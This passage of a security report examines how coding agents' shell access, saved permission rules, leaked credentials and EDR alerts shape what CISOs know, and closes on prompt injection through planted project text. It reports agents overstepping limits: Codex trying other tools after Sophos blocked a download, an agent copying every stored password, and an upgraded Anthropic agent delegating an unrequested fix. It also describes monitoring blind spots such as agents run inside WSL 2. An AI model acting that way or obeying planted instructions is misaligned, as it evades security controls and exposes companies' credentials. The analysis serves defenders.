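A saved rule is therefore weak evidence that a developer considered the access and judged it safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A security team that treats the settings file as a record of developers' decisions will probably overestimate how much thought went into it.

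*Options, Not Clicks* also tested a version of "Always Allow" limited to a particular boundary, such as one folder. Participants chose it 3.5 times as often as the ordinary version, which covered everything a tool could do. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that some broad rules exist because the prompt offered nothing narrower.

### How far public files describe company laptops

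Public repositories contain many hobby projects and experiments, where a developer has less to lose than at work. People who upload a personal settings file may also be less careful than those who exclude it. Both would make UpGuard's percentages too high for companies. UpGuard also refers to the 4,101 files that allowed `rm` as "users", but one person with ten projects can contribute ten files. And a saved rule shows only that the agent could run a command without asking, not that it ever did.

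Settings files can also make access look smaller than it is. A developer who has turned off permission prompts has no reason to save rules, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips those prompts. A short list of rules may belong to a developer who approves nearly every action by hand or to one who has turned prompts off.

UpGuard argues that loose settings in a personal project can endanger a developer's employer. A permission rule applies to one project, but the login that `git push` uses may also give access to the developer's other repositories, including the company's. This risk applies only to developers who use the same laptop or GitHub account for personal and work projects, and UpGuard did not measure how many do.

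SecurityBrief quotes Greg Pollock, UpGuard's director of research, saying that security teams "lack visibility into what AI agents are touching". His claim is plausible, but UpGuard's data cannot establish it, because the company read developers' files and did not ask security teams what they knew.

No published study appears to have sampled the permission rules on company laptops. Anthropic's figures presumably include people at work, but Anthropic does not separate them from hobbyists. The nearest thing to evidence from inside a company is Anthropic's account of one customer, Gusto. Anthropic writes that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts, and this was pushing them to bypass permission checks entirely.

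### Credentials in the settings

Settings files can also contain passwords and keys. Lakera, an AI security company owned by Check Point, found that when a developer chose "allow always" in Claude Code, the tool could save the exact text of the command, including any password or access token in it. The settings file was in the project folder, and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, did not exclude it by default when a developer published the project.

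Lakera monitored about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of the files, or about one in 13, contained credentials. These files came from 30 packages, only about one in 1,550 of those monitored. The credentials included GitHub tokens and npm publishing tokens, which a thief could use to release altered versions of a developer's software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes all the credentials as live, although Lakera's list includes passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines. TechTalks adds that secret scanners, programs that search code for exposed credentials, often miss these because they are inside saved shell commands.

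Unpublished settings files can also contain credentials. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, Christian (2026) describes opening a Claude Code settings file to fix an MCP server and finding 37 credentials in plain text. Christian had expected general patterns, such as permission to run `npm test`. This is one developer's experience, but it shows that a regular user can misunderstand what the tool's settings contain.

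MCP configuration files, which list the servers an agent can connect to, have a similar problem. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners, partly blames setup guides that tell developers to paste keys into the file. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets on GitGuardian's list, and PostgreSQL database connection details made up 14%. An agent with a database login can reach company data that isn't stored on the laptop.

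GitGuardian's count shows the size of the leak, but it does not report what share of MCP configuration files contained a secret, so we can't tell how common it is to store secrets in them. Private files may contain credentials more often than public ones. GitGuardian (2026) found that companies' internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code, perhaps because developers take more care with code that strangers can read.

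### MCP servers and skills on developers' machines

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) uses anonymised data from developers' own machines, which avoids the bias of public repositories. Snyk sells security tools for developers, including one for agents. Snyk found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools, each of which may have its own permissions.

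One in seven developers with an MCP server had at least one security finding, and one in 12 had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Among all the developers studied, the shares were about 7% and 4%. Snyk also confirmed 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, the text an agent reads to learn what a tool does. This is a count of findings, so one popular server installed on many laptops could account for a large part of it. The count also doesn't show whether any agent obeyed the injected text.

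Kapner and colleagues found two more ways that added components can change what runs on a laptop. Among public repositories that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named a server's package without pinning its version, so an update could change the code without changing the settings. Among public repositories with skills, 5.1% had a skill that pre-approved a broad range of tools. In Claude Code, that approval lasts only until the user's next message, so a later check of the saved allow rules would not show it.

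Snyk also studied skills at companies that were helping it develop its product for securing agents. Snyk found that nearly one in four developers had at least one skill, and those developers had 18 on average. More than one in ten skills referred to outside software or instructions hosted elsewhere, which their owners can change after a security team has approved the skill. These are the closest published figures to a survey of agents' settings inside companies, but Snyk counted installed components, not permission rules, and companies that volunteer for such a programme probably use agents more than most.

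## What endpoint monitoring records when agents work

An agent's settings file shows what it may do without asking, but not what it did. Most companies' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software already keeps a partial record of what it did, logging the programs that start on a laptop, the files they change and the addresses they contact. The software also raises an alert or blocks a program when activity matches one of its rules. Security companies wrote many of these rules to catch human intruders, and coding agents now trigger them.

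### One command in the record

When Claude Code runs `npm test` on a Windows laptop, the EDR record links `claude.exe` to the shell it started, then to npm and whatever the test script starts. `claude.exe` carries Anthropic's digital signature, which is evidence that the file came from Anthropic and that nobody has altered it. The entries include the time, the command text and the account name, which is the developer's.

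Endpoint monitoring normally doesn't record the developer's request, the text the agent had read or the model's reasons for choosing a command. If an agent uploads a file to a web address, the developer may have asked for the upload, the model may have decided that the task needed it, or a planted instruction in the project's documentation may have caused it. The recorded chain of programs can look the same in all three cases.

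Although an agent and the developer use the same account, an analyst can often tell which commands the agent ran by checking the chain of parent processes for `claude.exe`, which does not appear above a command typed into an ordinary terminal window. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that EDR, which Elastic sells, cannot tell an agent's actions from the developer's.

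The chain is less helpful in some common situations. Cursor, a modified version of the editor VS Code, has a built-in terminal, so commands the developer types there also appear beneath the editor. An agent can also work through other programs. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) gives the example of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, opening Word to edit a document. The record names Word as the program that made the edit.

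Microsoft's EDR product, Defender, has no field that marks an action as an AI's, according to the consultancy Security Risk Advisors. The consultancy therefore scores actions from 0 to 100 by how confidently they can be attributed to an AI. An action by Claude's own program scores at least 90. An edit by Word scores between 50 and 79 if Claude was active shortly before and had read the same file in the same user session. A score from 30 to 49 is too weak to attribute the action confidently. These scores are rules of thumb, not measured probabilities, and even a score of 100 shows only that an agent acted, not whether the developer wanted it to.

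### Agents and their twins

Program names are also an unreliable way to detect agents. A developer can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and the record will show only that Python ran. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examined whether behaviour could reveal such an agent instead.

One argument is that any agent can have a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script, starts the same shell and makes the same pattern of connections, but contacts a service unrelated to AI. A rule based only on processes and connections has to treat the two alike, so it either flags both, which raises a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent.

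To test this, Canale and Soulis built 12 simple agents, three twins and six other harmless workloads, and ran each five times on one Windows workstation. One of their rules flagged any program with an open encrypted web connection and a shell beneath it. It caught 10 of the 12 agents, but it also flagged all three twins and `npm install`, the everyday command that adds JavaScript libraries to a project. Among the workstation's other programs, it flagged the VS Code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop.

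Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks whether the remote address belongs to an AI service. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected every agent in at least three of five runs. This result slightly overstates the detector's accuracy, because they had corrected a rule after an earlier version wrongly flagged one of those workloads. They also acknowledge that a more sophisticated detector might catch subtler patterns, such as a command run immediately after a model's reply. But even a perfect detector of this kind would only identify the program as an agent, without showing why it ran a particular command.

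### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives the most detailed public figures on the detection rules that AI agents trigger. Sophos, which sells EDR software, took seven days of data from customers' Windows machines in June 2026 and selected the rule hits from programs that AI agents had started, directly or indirectly. It counted unique machines, so one laptop with hundreds of alerts could not dominate the results.

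Of the hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% were for credential access, meaning attempts to get at stored passwords, keys or login sessions. Another 28.8% were for execution, meaning running code in a way attackers often do. A further 4.1% came from a separate protection that stopped agents from running little-known programs, and none of those programs appeared malicious.

Sophos also has silent rules, which log an action without stopping it. The largest categories under these rules were evasion (hiding from security software), at 38.5%, and command and control (contact with an outside machine that could be sending instructions), at 34.0%. Sophos attributes these to agents' network calls, the programs they start and the way they write commands.

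These percentages are shares of rule hits, so they do not mean that 56% of agents tried to read passwords. Sophos does not say how many machines ran agents, so the data cannot show how often an agent on an ordinary laptop triggers a rule.

The number of machines that triggered one may also be small. The three blocking percentages match 41, 21 and 3 machines out of 73, the smallest total that gives all three, although many larger totals also do. If the total was 73, one more machine in a category would have raised its share by about one percentage point.

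In one case Sophos describes, Claude Code was using an add-on that lets an agent control a web browser. The add-on decrypted sensitive data that the browser had stored, as password-stealing malware does. Sophos judged this almost certainly harmless but thought its rule was right to block it. That rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits, so a popular add-on may explain a good part of the headline figure.

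In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website. Sophos blocked the built-in Windows tool that Codex was using because attackers often use the same tool to fetch malware. Over about ten minutes, Codex tried several variations and then a second built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to suggest that a live person was directing an attack, but Sophos says harmless agents now do it routinely.

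### How many alerts point to a real problem

In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) analysed a much larger set of alerts for Intezer, which sells software that sorts security alerts automatically. Of about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, roughly 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI, and the monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks without an attack, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

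The confirmed attacks that Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. The main risk was developers launching agents with permission prompts turned off. EDR can record this when the developer uses an option in the command that starts the agent, but that command would not show a mode set in a settings file. Fishbein also describes an agent that copied every password in the Mac's password store to a temporary file to get one access token. The agent was doing legitimate work, but it briefly exposed all the passwords.

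Intezer made these classifications itself, and it sells automatic alert sorting, so it benefits if most alerts need no human attention. The 73,000 alerts also include some about emails and sign-ins to AI services, so 94.1% is not the share of shell-command alerts that were harmless. Still, the finding agrees with Sophos's cases, in which activity that looked like an attack usually wasn't one.

Fishbein points out that suspicious activity a laptop's owner knew nothing about used to be strong evidence that an intruder had taken over the machine. Analysts now have to check first whether an agent caused it.

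### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

In July 2026, analysts at Elastic could tell that an agent had acted on a developer's Mac, but not whether anything was wrong. Elastic's software had flagged tunnel and VPN programs on the Mac on July 20, and the number of alerts about programs started by AI tools jumped on July 22.

A tunnel connects a laptop to an outside service that gives a program on the laptop a public web address. People elsewhere can then reach that program without any change to the company's firewall, because the laptop opened the connection from inside.

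On July 23, a Claude Code session ran with an option that reduces permission prompts. Shells running under it waited for a login page at a public tunnel address to respond, sent it a username and password, and fetched a summary of spending. The session also opened a tunnel through a second provider to a program on the Mac. It then installed background services to keep the application and its tunnels running after a restart, including one that checked every minute whether the public address still worked.

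Elastic's analysts found this session through two searches, one for web domains with a bad reputation and one for related behaviour alerts. Several rules had fired, but none covered the whole sequence. When the analysts pieced the sequence together, its main steps fitted two quite different explanations.

| What the record shows | If it was ordinary work | If it was an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| A password sent to a temporary public address | The developer was testing a login page | Someone was getting into an exposed application |
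| Repeated requests until the page responded | The script was waiting for the application to start | Malware was checking in with its operator |
| A tunnel to a program on the Mac | The developer wanted to use a dashboard from elsewhere | An outsider wanted a way past the firewall |
| Services that keep the tunnel running | The dashboard had to survive a restart | The outsider wanted to keep that access |

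The script's status messages included the Russian word for "check". An analyst who already suspected an attack could take that as a clue to the attacker's origin, but many developers write in Russian. Reputation databases flagged the tunnel services' domains, but this didn't help either, because attackers and developers both use those services.

The ordinary explanation seems somewhat more likely. The background services had names related to the application's, and the session included requests for advertising and spending figures, which suggests a business dashboard. But an intruder who controlled the agent could have left the same record, and the analysts did not have the request that started the session. Elastic still recommends treating such a case as severe, because a tunnel can expose a private application to the internet whatever the developer intended.

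Analysts at Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for intrusions, faced a similar problem but had the agent's own records. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer's Linux machine that at least two groups of attackers had broken into. The developer was using Codex to build two web applications and to hunt for the malware, so the agent's and the attackers' commands appeared in the same set of alerts. Codex set off one alert by checking whether an application was responding, because attackers look for local services in much the same way.

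To separate the two, Huntress analysts read Codex's session logs and chat history and matched the times against the EDR record. This showed what the developer had asked for. The work was slow, and it would have been harder if the attackers, who deleted more than 40 system logs, had also deleted Codex's logs.

Microsoft has started to add this kind of context to Defender. A preview feature uses hooks to check the user's prompt, the action the agent is about to take and its result for prompt injection. It supports Claude Code and the terminal version of Copilot, but not Codex or Cursor. Hooks do not always supply the missing context. Elastic, which logs its developers' Cursor sessions across the company, does not collect prompts or the model's reasoning and acknowledges that "intent stays out of frame".

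### The claim that agents are invisible

Oded Vanunu, a researcher at the security company Check Point, argued at the RSAC 2026 security conference that coding tools' broad file access and high privileges make them invisible to EDR and other security products. This account comes from daily.dev's *How AI Coding Tools Crushed the Endpoint Security Fortress*, a short summary of a news report.

Endpoint monitoring can record what agents do, down to the text of individual commands. Sophos and Elastic both recorded agents this way, and Sophos blocked some of the commands. Both companies sell EDR software and have a reason to show that it works, but they published enough detail about particular cases to be convincing.

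Vanunu, whose team had reported six vulnerabilities in coding tools, argued that attackers no longer need traditional malware because they can put malicious instructions in configuration files. Check Point found flaws in Claude Code that let hidden commands run as soon as a developer opened an untrusted project. A line of text in a configuration file is not a malicious program, so EDR may have nothing to flag until the agent acts on it. When a command does run, it runs under a program that the company knows and trusts.

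The Sophos and Elastic records also contain only activity that the software caught, so they cannot show how much it missed. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows, none of their detectors on the Windows side found it. They did not test commercial EDR products, but any product that watches only the Windows side would face the same obstacle. An agent can also edit files or contact websites from within its own process, without starting a shell, which leaves fewer signs in the record of which program started which.

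The evidence supports a more modest claim than Vanunu's. EDR can record the shell commands that agents run on the systems it covers, but it usually cannot show who or what prompted them. A CISO can therefore have a long list of commands and still misjudge how much access the agents have.

### The cost of silencing trusted agents

Security teams that receive hundreds of harmless alerts from coding agents will want to suppress these alerts, most simply by telling the EDR software to ignore everything that runs under a signed agent. This exception would also suppress alerts about an attack, because a Claude Code session that is following an attacker's instructions has the same signature and user account as any other session. In *Commanding attention*, written for the security company Red Canary, Griggs reports that attackers already abuse tools such as Claude Code to steal credentials.

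By Fishbein's figures, closing every AI-related alert would have spared analysts nearly 69,000 harmless ones, but they would have missed about 4,200 that pointed to a real risk. The data contain no confirmed attack through a company's own agent, so they cannot be used to estimate how much damage such an attack would do if nobody was reviewing the alerts.

Intezer's automatic sorting system closed 81.7% of these alerts without showing them to an analyst, although it had rated only 79.8% as benign. It must therefore have closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, or roughly 1,400, that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Fishbein does not explain these closures, but many may have been correct because the system's ratings were often too severe. A single detection at one customer, triggered by a coding agent setting up a shell environment, accounted for 55% of all critical ratings.

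The Hacker News, in its report on the Sophos data, suggests relaxing some rules for agents and keeping others. A team could relax the rules on execution when a known agent works in its usual folder or downloads from a reputable site, but keep the rules on credentials for every program. Codex could then have downloaded its Python installer, while the browser add-on would still have triggered a block. The drawback is that some harmless tools would stay blocked. A site's reputation is also poor protection if anyone can upload files to it, as on GitHub.

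Elastic similarly advises analysts not to close alerts about passwords in web requests, tunnels or persistent background services just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process chain. Alerts that only report an agent starting another program can serve as background until one of those more serious signs appears.

In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, a software engineer calls it "futile" to try to tell agents from people and recommends monitoring agents as if they were people. This would avoid the blind spot that comes from trusting agents, and it makes sense for deciding whether to block an action, since a stolen password does the same damage whoever took it. It is less useful after an alert, because the right response depends on the cause. The company has to deal with an employee who stole data, but if planted text caused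 the theft, it has to find that text before another developer's agent reads it.

Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, which limits what they can reach and keeps their activity apart from the developer's. An analyst could then tell that commands run there probably came from the agent. But the WSL 2 test shows that a virtual machine can also hide an agent from monitoring on the laptop, so a company that isolates its agents this way needs monitoring inside the virtual machine as well.

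## Why the access is misjudged

Some security leaders may not know that a coding agent can run shell commands on a developer's laptop. Others may know this but not know how many of their developers' agents do it, or under what settings. Still others may know and have accepted it, or have no practical way to limit it, which outsiders can mistake for ignorance.

Security companies, researchers and CISOs have offered at least seven explanations, not all of them for the same mistake. Nobody appears to have tested any of them by comparing what CISOs believed with what agents on their networks could do, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

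### Reviewing an agent as an online service

Before a company buys an online service, its security team usually uses a questionnaire to ask the supplier where it keeps customer data, who can see that data and which security audits the supplier has passed. These questions are sensible for software that runs in the supplier's data centre, but even if the supplier answers them all well, its coding agent will still run commands on a laptop with the developer's rights.

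Shrivu Shankar, vice-president of AI strategy at a security company, gives this explanation in Abnormal AI's interview *The Hidden Risks of AI Coding Tools* (2026). Shankar says that most organisations assess coding agents this way, and that only a minority of security leaders fully grasp the danger. The claim is unusually direct, but it is based on Shankar's own conversations, with no count of people or companies. Abnormal AI also sells software that detects unusual behaviour, the kind of remedy Shankar recommends.

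If Shankar is right, companies' review files should contain a lot about data retention and almost nothing about whose account the agent's commands run under. Nobody seems to have published such files, but *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) offers some indirect support. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals and found that they most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Those processes may well include their old questionnaires.

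Some security teams ask better questions about agents. *Zero risk isn't the job*, by Anthropic's deputy CISO Jason Clinton (2026), lists four that the company's security team asks about any agent: what untrusted material it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and what record it leaves. A team that asked the second question about Claude Code would discover its shell access almost immediately. But Anthropic makes a coding agent, so its security team is hardly typical.

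### Approving autocomplete and getting an agent

A security team may also have assessed a product correctly and then missed a change to it. GitHub Copilot, for example, moved from autocomplete to agents under the same name. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, an industry report prepared with companies that sell endpoint security, lists this shift as one of three that most companies' security programmes were not built for.

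| Date | Change to Copilot | What it could run on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub releases a preview | Nothing |
| February 2023 | The business version becomes generally available | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Agent mode appears in preview | Shell commands |
| April 2025 | Agent mode starts to reach all VS Code users | Shell commands |
| June 2026 | GitHub announces a company-wide setting that stops developers from skipping permission prompts | Shell commands, with prompts the company can enforce |

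When a company approved the business version in early 2023, the program could not run anything. About two years later, an ordinary editor update gave the company's developers an agent, unless an administrator had switched the feature off. The contract and the product name stayed the same, so no new purchase triggered a second review.

If much of the problem comes from security teams approving Copilot before it could run commands, companies that bought it early should misjudge its access more than companies that first approved it in 2026. No published survey seems to have compared the two groups. The explanation also doesn't fit Claude Code, which could run commands from its first release and which most of the engineering leaders in LeadDev's survey had adopted.

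Updates can still make a review of an agent out of date. Anthropic's switch to auto mode did this for any team that had relied on permission prompts, and a new model can do it even when the settings stay the same. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. In November 2025, the team moved it to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. The agent then asked another agent to write a fix for the fault it had found, though nobody had told it to. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing limits worked. But a team that had judged the agent only by its past behaviour would have been wrong about it once the model changed.

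### Access without an access request

Employees usually get access to a company system by sending a request to the identity team, which manages accounts and access rights. The request names the person, the system and the reason, and a manager approves it. A coding agent on a laptop needs no such request. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, points out that the agent gets no account of its own. The developer grants access by clicking on a permission prompt, and the only record of this may be in a settings file on the laptop.

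The identity team's records could therefore be complete and correct without showing any agents on laptops. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, warns about agents that IT departments never formally set up. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, while another 32% had records that were not real-time. These figures include agents on company servers, which are probably easier to list because they often have their own credentials. The share of organisations that could list every agent on a developer's laptop may be even lower.

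An identity team approves a developer's rights for use by a person. The team could argue that this review also covers a coding agent, because the agent adds no rights. Heaton grants that the arrangement was reasonable while only the developer used those rights, but the agent is a program open to prompt injection.

Approving a permission prompt is a poor substitute for an access review. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

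### Policies written for chatbots

Many companies wrote their first AI rules when the obvious danger was an employee pasting customer records or source code into ChatGPT. A rule against pasting doesn't cover an agent that can open and delete the files itself.

For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers. One described a policy that began with senior leaders' fear of leaking proprietary information, which led them at first to discourage outside AI tools. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises earlier research that similarly found organisations worried mainly about privacy and data leakage, and less about whether AI-written code was secure.

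If old policies still shape how CISOs think, we would expect CISOs to worry more about leaks than about excessive access, and there is some evidence that they do. Beyond Identity reports that the CISOs it surveyed feared data leakage most, followed by shadow AI, ungoverned agents and over-privileged access. In *5 unexpected takeaways and one big prediction from RSAC*, the founder of a security startup describes meeting CISOs at the 2026 conference who worried that they didn't fully know where their company's data was going.

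But a CISO who ranks leaks first hasn't necessarily overlooked the shell, since an agent can use it to leak data. Clinton, who understands what agents can do, also considers a data leak the most likely threat from agents at many organisations. The policies themselves would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published a representative sample. Some guidance already covers more than the data employees paste in. A Cloud Security Alliance article on the risks of Claude notes that MCP gives the model other sources of data.

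### Commands that look like the developer's own

An agent's commands look much like its user's in EDR records, and a programmer running `git` and `npm` all day doesn't prompt an investigation. A security team could therefore have months of records of agent activity and see no reason to review them.

Pogorelec (2026) reports that 40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions. The figure comes from a Palo Alto Networks report on cloud security, so it may not apply to laptops. The records from Sophos and Elastic disprove Shankar's stronger claim that existing endpoint tools do not monitor agents' local actions at all.

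The similarity between agents and developers is therefore a better explanation of why security teams don't check whether agents run commands, since it cannot explain why a team that checked would still not know.

Default settings also make it harder to find out why an agent ran a command. Clinton explains that Anthropic's products can stream a record of the agent's activity to a company's monitoring system. The stream includes the text of users' prompts by default for Claude Cowork, but the company has to turn that on for Claude Code.

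### Behaviour that vendors do not call a flaw

Security teams learn about many software problems from vulnerability notices. Once a software maker confirms a flaw, the flaw usually gets an entry in a public database, and scanning tools can then flag every computer with the affected version. If the maker decides that the user chose the behaviour, the scanners have nothing to flag. According to Heaton, GitHub took this view after the security company Adversa AI reported an attack on the terminal version of Copilot.

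As a result, security teams would know about bugs in coding agents but have little idea of what the agents can do when they work as designed. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on individual cases, and nobody has counted how many reports agent makers turn down.

Security teams can also find out from the news and from published research. GitHub gave its reply to The Register, a news site, so anyone who followed security news could have read about the dispute. Researchers have disclosed serious flaws in coding agents, and *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes one from September 2026 that affected Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. A security team that read about it would have had good reason to ask what else those agents could do, but it might have just installed the update and considered the matter closed.

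Ordinary shell access would never appear in a vulnerability notice, because it is a feature that the makers advertise. Information about it is easy to find, though. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit whose guidance many security teams use, states near the top that coding agents run shell commands and that many developers leave them on auto-accept.

### Buying under pressure

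The last explanation is that engineering departments adopt agents too quickly for security teams to examine them properly. One engineer complained to Bappy and colleagues that "many executives are really pushing it too much" without understanding the vulnerabilities. Several others described workplaces where pressure to ship code quickly discouraged careful security work. Clinton hears most often from other CISOs that their boards want them to move fast and that governance makes security look like the bottleneck.

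Pressure to adopt AI explains why companies have weak controls better than it explains why a CISO would be unaware of the access. If pressure caused the misjudgements, they would be worst at the companies that adopted agents fastest, but a CISO under pressure may still understand the danger. NetFoundry's *Every CISO feels the pressure to secure AI. Almost none feel ready* (2026) surveyed 200 CISOs and other technology executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees. It found that 93% were concerned about new security risks from AI, and 85% were not fully confident that their current security products could protect their AI systems. NetFoundry sells secure networking software and benefits from that worry, but even so, these executives don't seem to think AI is harmless.

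There is also little evidence that engineering departments buy the tools without involving security staff. The engineers and CISOs quoted here describe pressure to adopt AI, but they don't say who signed the contract or whether anyone from security saw it first.

### An engineer who was surprised

Even someone using an agent can miss what it can do, as one participant did in the study by Bappy and colleagues. After the interviews, 14 of the 15 engineers completed a programming task with Gemini CLI, an agent that works in the terminal. One of them, a machine-learning engineer with four years' experience, chose to set up a new project because he would use AI for that kind of work "without any thought". During the session he was alarmed to realise that the agent could run shell scripts. "It can execute a bash script on my PC," he said, and added that it could do anything it wanted. He told the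 researchers he would stop the agent at the first sign of a script he had not asked for.

He seems to have underestimated what the agent could do, and later he was probably wrong about which computer it was running on. The engineers worked through a link to a server that the researchers had set up with Gemini CLI installed, so the agent's commands would have run there and not on his PC. If he had run the agent on his own laptop, however, it could have had the access he feared.

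Other participants knew more. One had removed his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another began the coding session by writing a configuration file to constrain the agent. They had worked out these precautions without guidance from their employers. The study does not report how many of the 15 participants knew about shell access beforehand, and all were entry-level or mid-level engineers. It therefore can't show how common the surprise is, particularly among CISOs.

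*Let the Agent Do It?* supports a milder version of this point with a larger group. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 employees, and then surveyed 115. Practitioners generally understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure what agents did out of sight. A CISO who relies on developers to describe their agents' access may therefore get an honest but very incomplete answer.

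An engineer who uses a coding agent can be surprised to discover how much shell access it has. A CISO who has never watched an agent work hasn't had that experience, but does have staff who can read the documentation.

### Security chiefs who know and accept it

Many CISOs may have judged the access correctly and allowed it anyway. Clinton argues for allowing it because refusing requests for agents pushes employees to use them in secret, where the company has no records and usually no way to switch them off. But approving agents without controls will lead to incidents, so Clinton argues that the CISO's job is to make the risk visible and limit it, so that the company can deliberately accept what is left.

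Clinton is well aware of shell access and warns that Claude Code is riskier than Anthropic's more restricted products "if not governed well", because an agent could use an engineer's command-line tools to delete a production resource. The article is also marketing, published on a site that promotes Claude, and Anthropic gains when other CISOs approve agents. But the argument about secret use doesn't depend on who makes it, and surveys regularly find employees using unapproved AI tools.

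The agents' benefits also make it reasonable to accept their access. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a field study at Microsoft which found that developers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's terminal version had a sustained increase in merged pull requests. Abnormal AI's Shankar thinks most security leaders don't fully understand the danger, but also says they can't simply block the tools. An agent needs some access to be useful, and tight restrictions may slow engineers down.

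Other people who talk to CISOs describe them as alert to the problem. Townsend (2026) reports in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* that they are limiting agents with too many privileges. For *The New Security Agenda*, published by the investment firm a16z, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 87% expected security spending to rise, mainly because of attackers' use of AI and the new exposure created by their own companies' AI. The seven initiatives they chose most often for 2027 all involved AI, but several, such as automating security analysts' work, have nothing to do with limiting coding agents.

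Company leaders also hear blunt warnings. De la Garza and Lackey (October 2026) told a16z's portfolio companies in *Patch or Die* that "every AI agent is an insider threat".

Clinton, a security chief, has publicly argued for accepting the risk, but no CISO appears to have said publicly that their own team overlooked agents' shell access. Shankar, who accuses security teams of overlooking it, is not a CISO. We can infer little from this about how common the mistake is, because executives have obvious reasons not to admit it publicly.

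### Not knowing, not measuring and not acting

By late 2026, complete ignorance of shell access probably explains only a minority of cases, at least at companies that write a lot of software. The best evidence of such ignorance is the gap between security staff's and engineering leaders' answers about write access to code, but differences between the samples may account for much of that gap. Ignorance is more likely at a company that has few programmers, or that approved Copilot as autocomplete and never reviewed it again. Such a company could remain unaware if its reviews were designed for online services or its policies for chatbots.

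The evidence is much stronger that security leaders know about agents but don't measure what they do. Many executives in Okta's survey could not confidently say where their agents were, and the consulting firm BCG found that only 23% of respondents to its survey had applied monitoring or logging to agents. These results cover agents of every kind, but agents on laptops are probably no easier to monitor than the rest. The measurements are missing partly because no one files an access request for the agent and because its commands resemble the developer's.

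A CISO who knows that Claude Code runs commands can still underestimate its access by assuming that a developer reads and approves each one. If the company's developers have switched off the approval prompts, the CISO understands what the agent can do but greatly overestimates how much supervision it gets.

Security teams also often know about a risk without acting on it. In Zeltser's survey, the credentials agents use were among respondents' top worries, but also among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. Some organisations without dedicated controls may rely on general ones that work well enough, and others may have more urgent problems. *5 unexpected takeaways and one big prediction from RSAC*, written by a security founder, observes that CISOs do nothing about many problems, sometimes for very good reasons, and that vendors compete mainly with that choice.

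It is hard to tell from a survey whether inaction reflects a decision. Clinton holds that people with the authority to accept a risk should do so deliberately, which implies that someone has estimated its size and taken responsibility for accepting it. A CISO who doesn't know how many laptops run agents without approval prompts has accepted the risk without knowing how large it is.

About a quarter of Zeltser's respondents worked at organisations where no single person had that authority. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability for AI security with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet settled who was accountable. Respondents in the second group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable, though the group is small and their organisations may just be at an earlier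 stage with AI. If developers at organisations without a single owner run agents with full shell access, they may well be doing so without anyone having decided to allow it.

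## What controlled attacks have shown

Researchers have tested whether a developer's request determines what a coding agent's shell commands do. A CISO may assume that it does, even when they know that agents run such commands. The researchers planted instructions in material that agents read during ordinary work, and the agents often accepted them. It is much less certain how often this would have harmed a company, because some tests stop well before any data is lost.

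### From outside text to a command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a feature to an open-source project. The agent reads the project's documentation, where an attacker has inserted a command disguised as a routine step. If the model treats this as an instruction, it requests the command, which then runs with the developer's permissions like any other.

An attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a repository, a skill, a web page or the output of an MCP server. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that coding agents are vulnerable because their design does not separate instructions from data, and that safety filters are a fragile defence until that changes.

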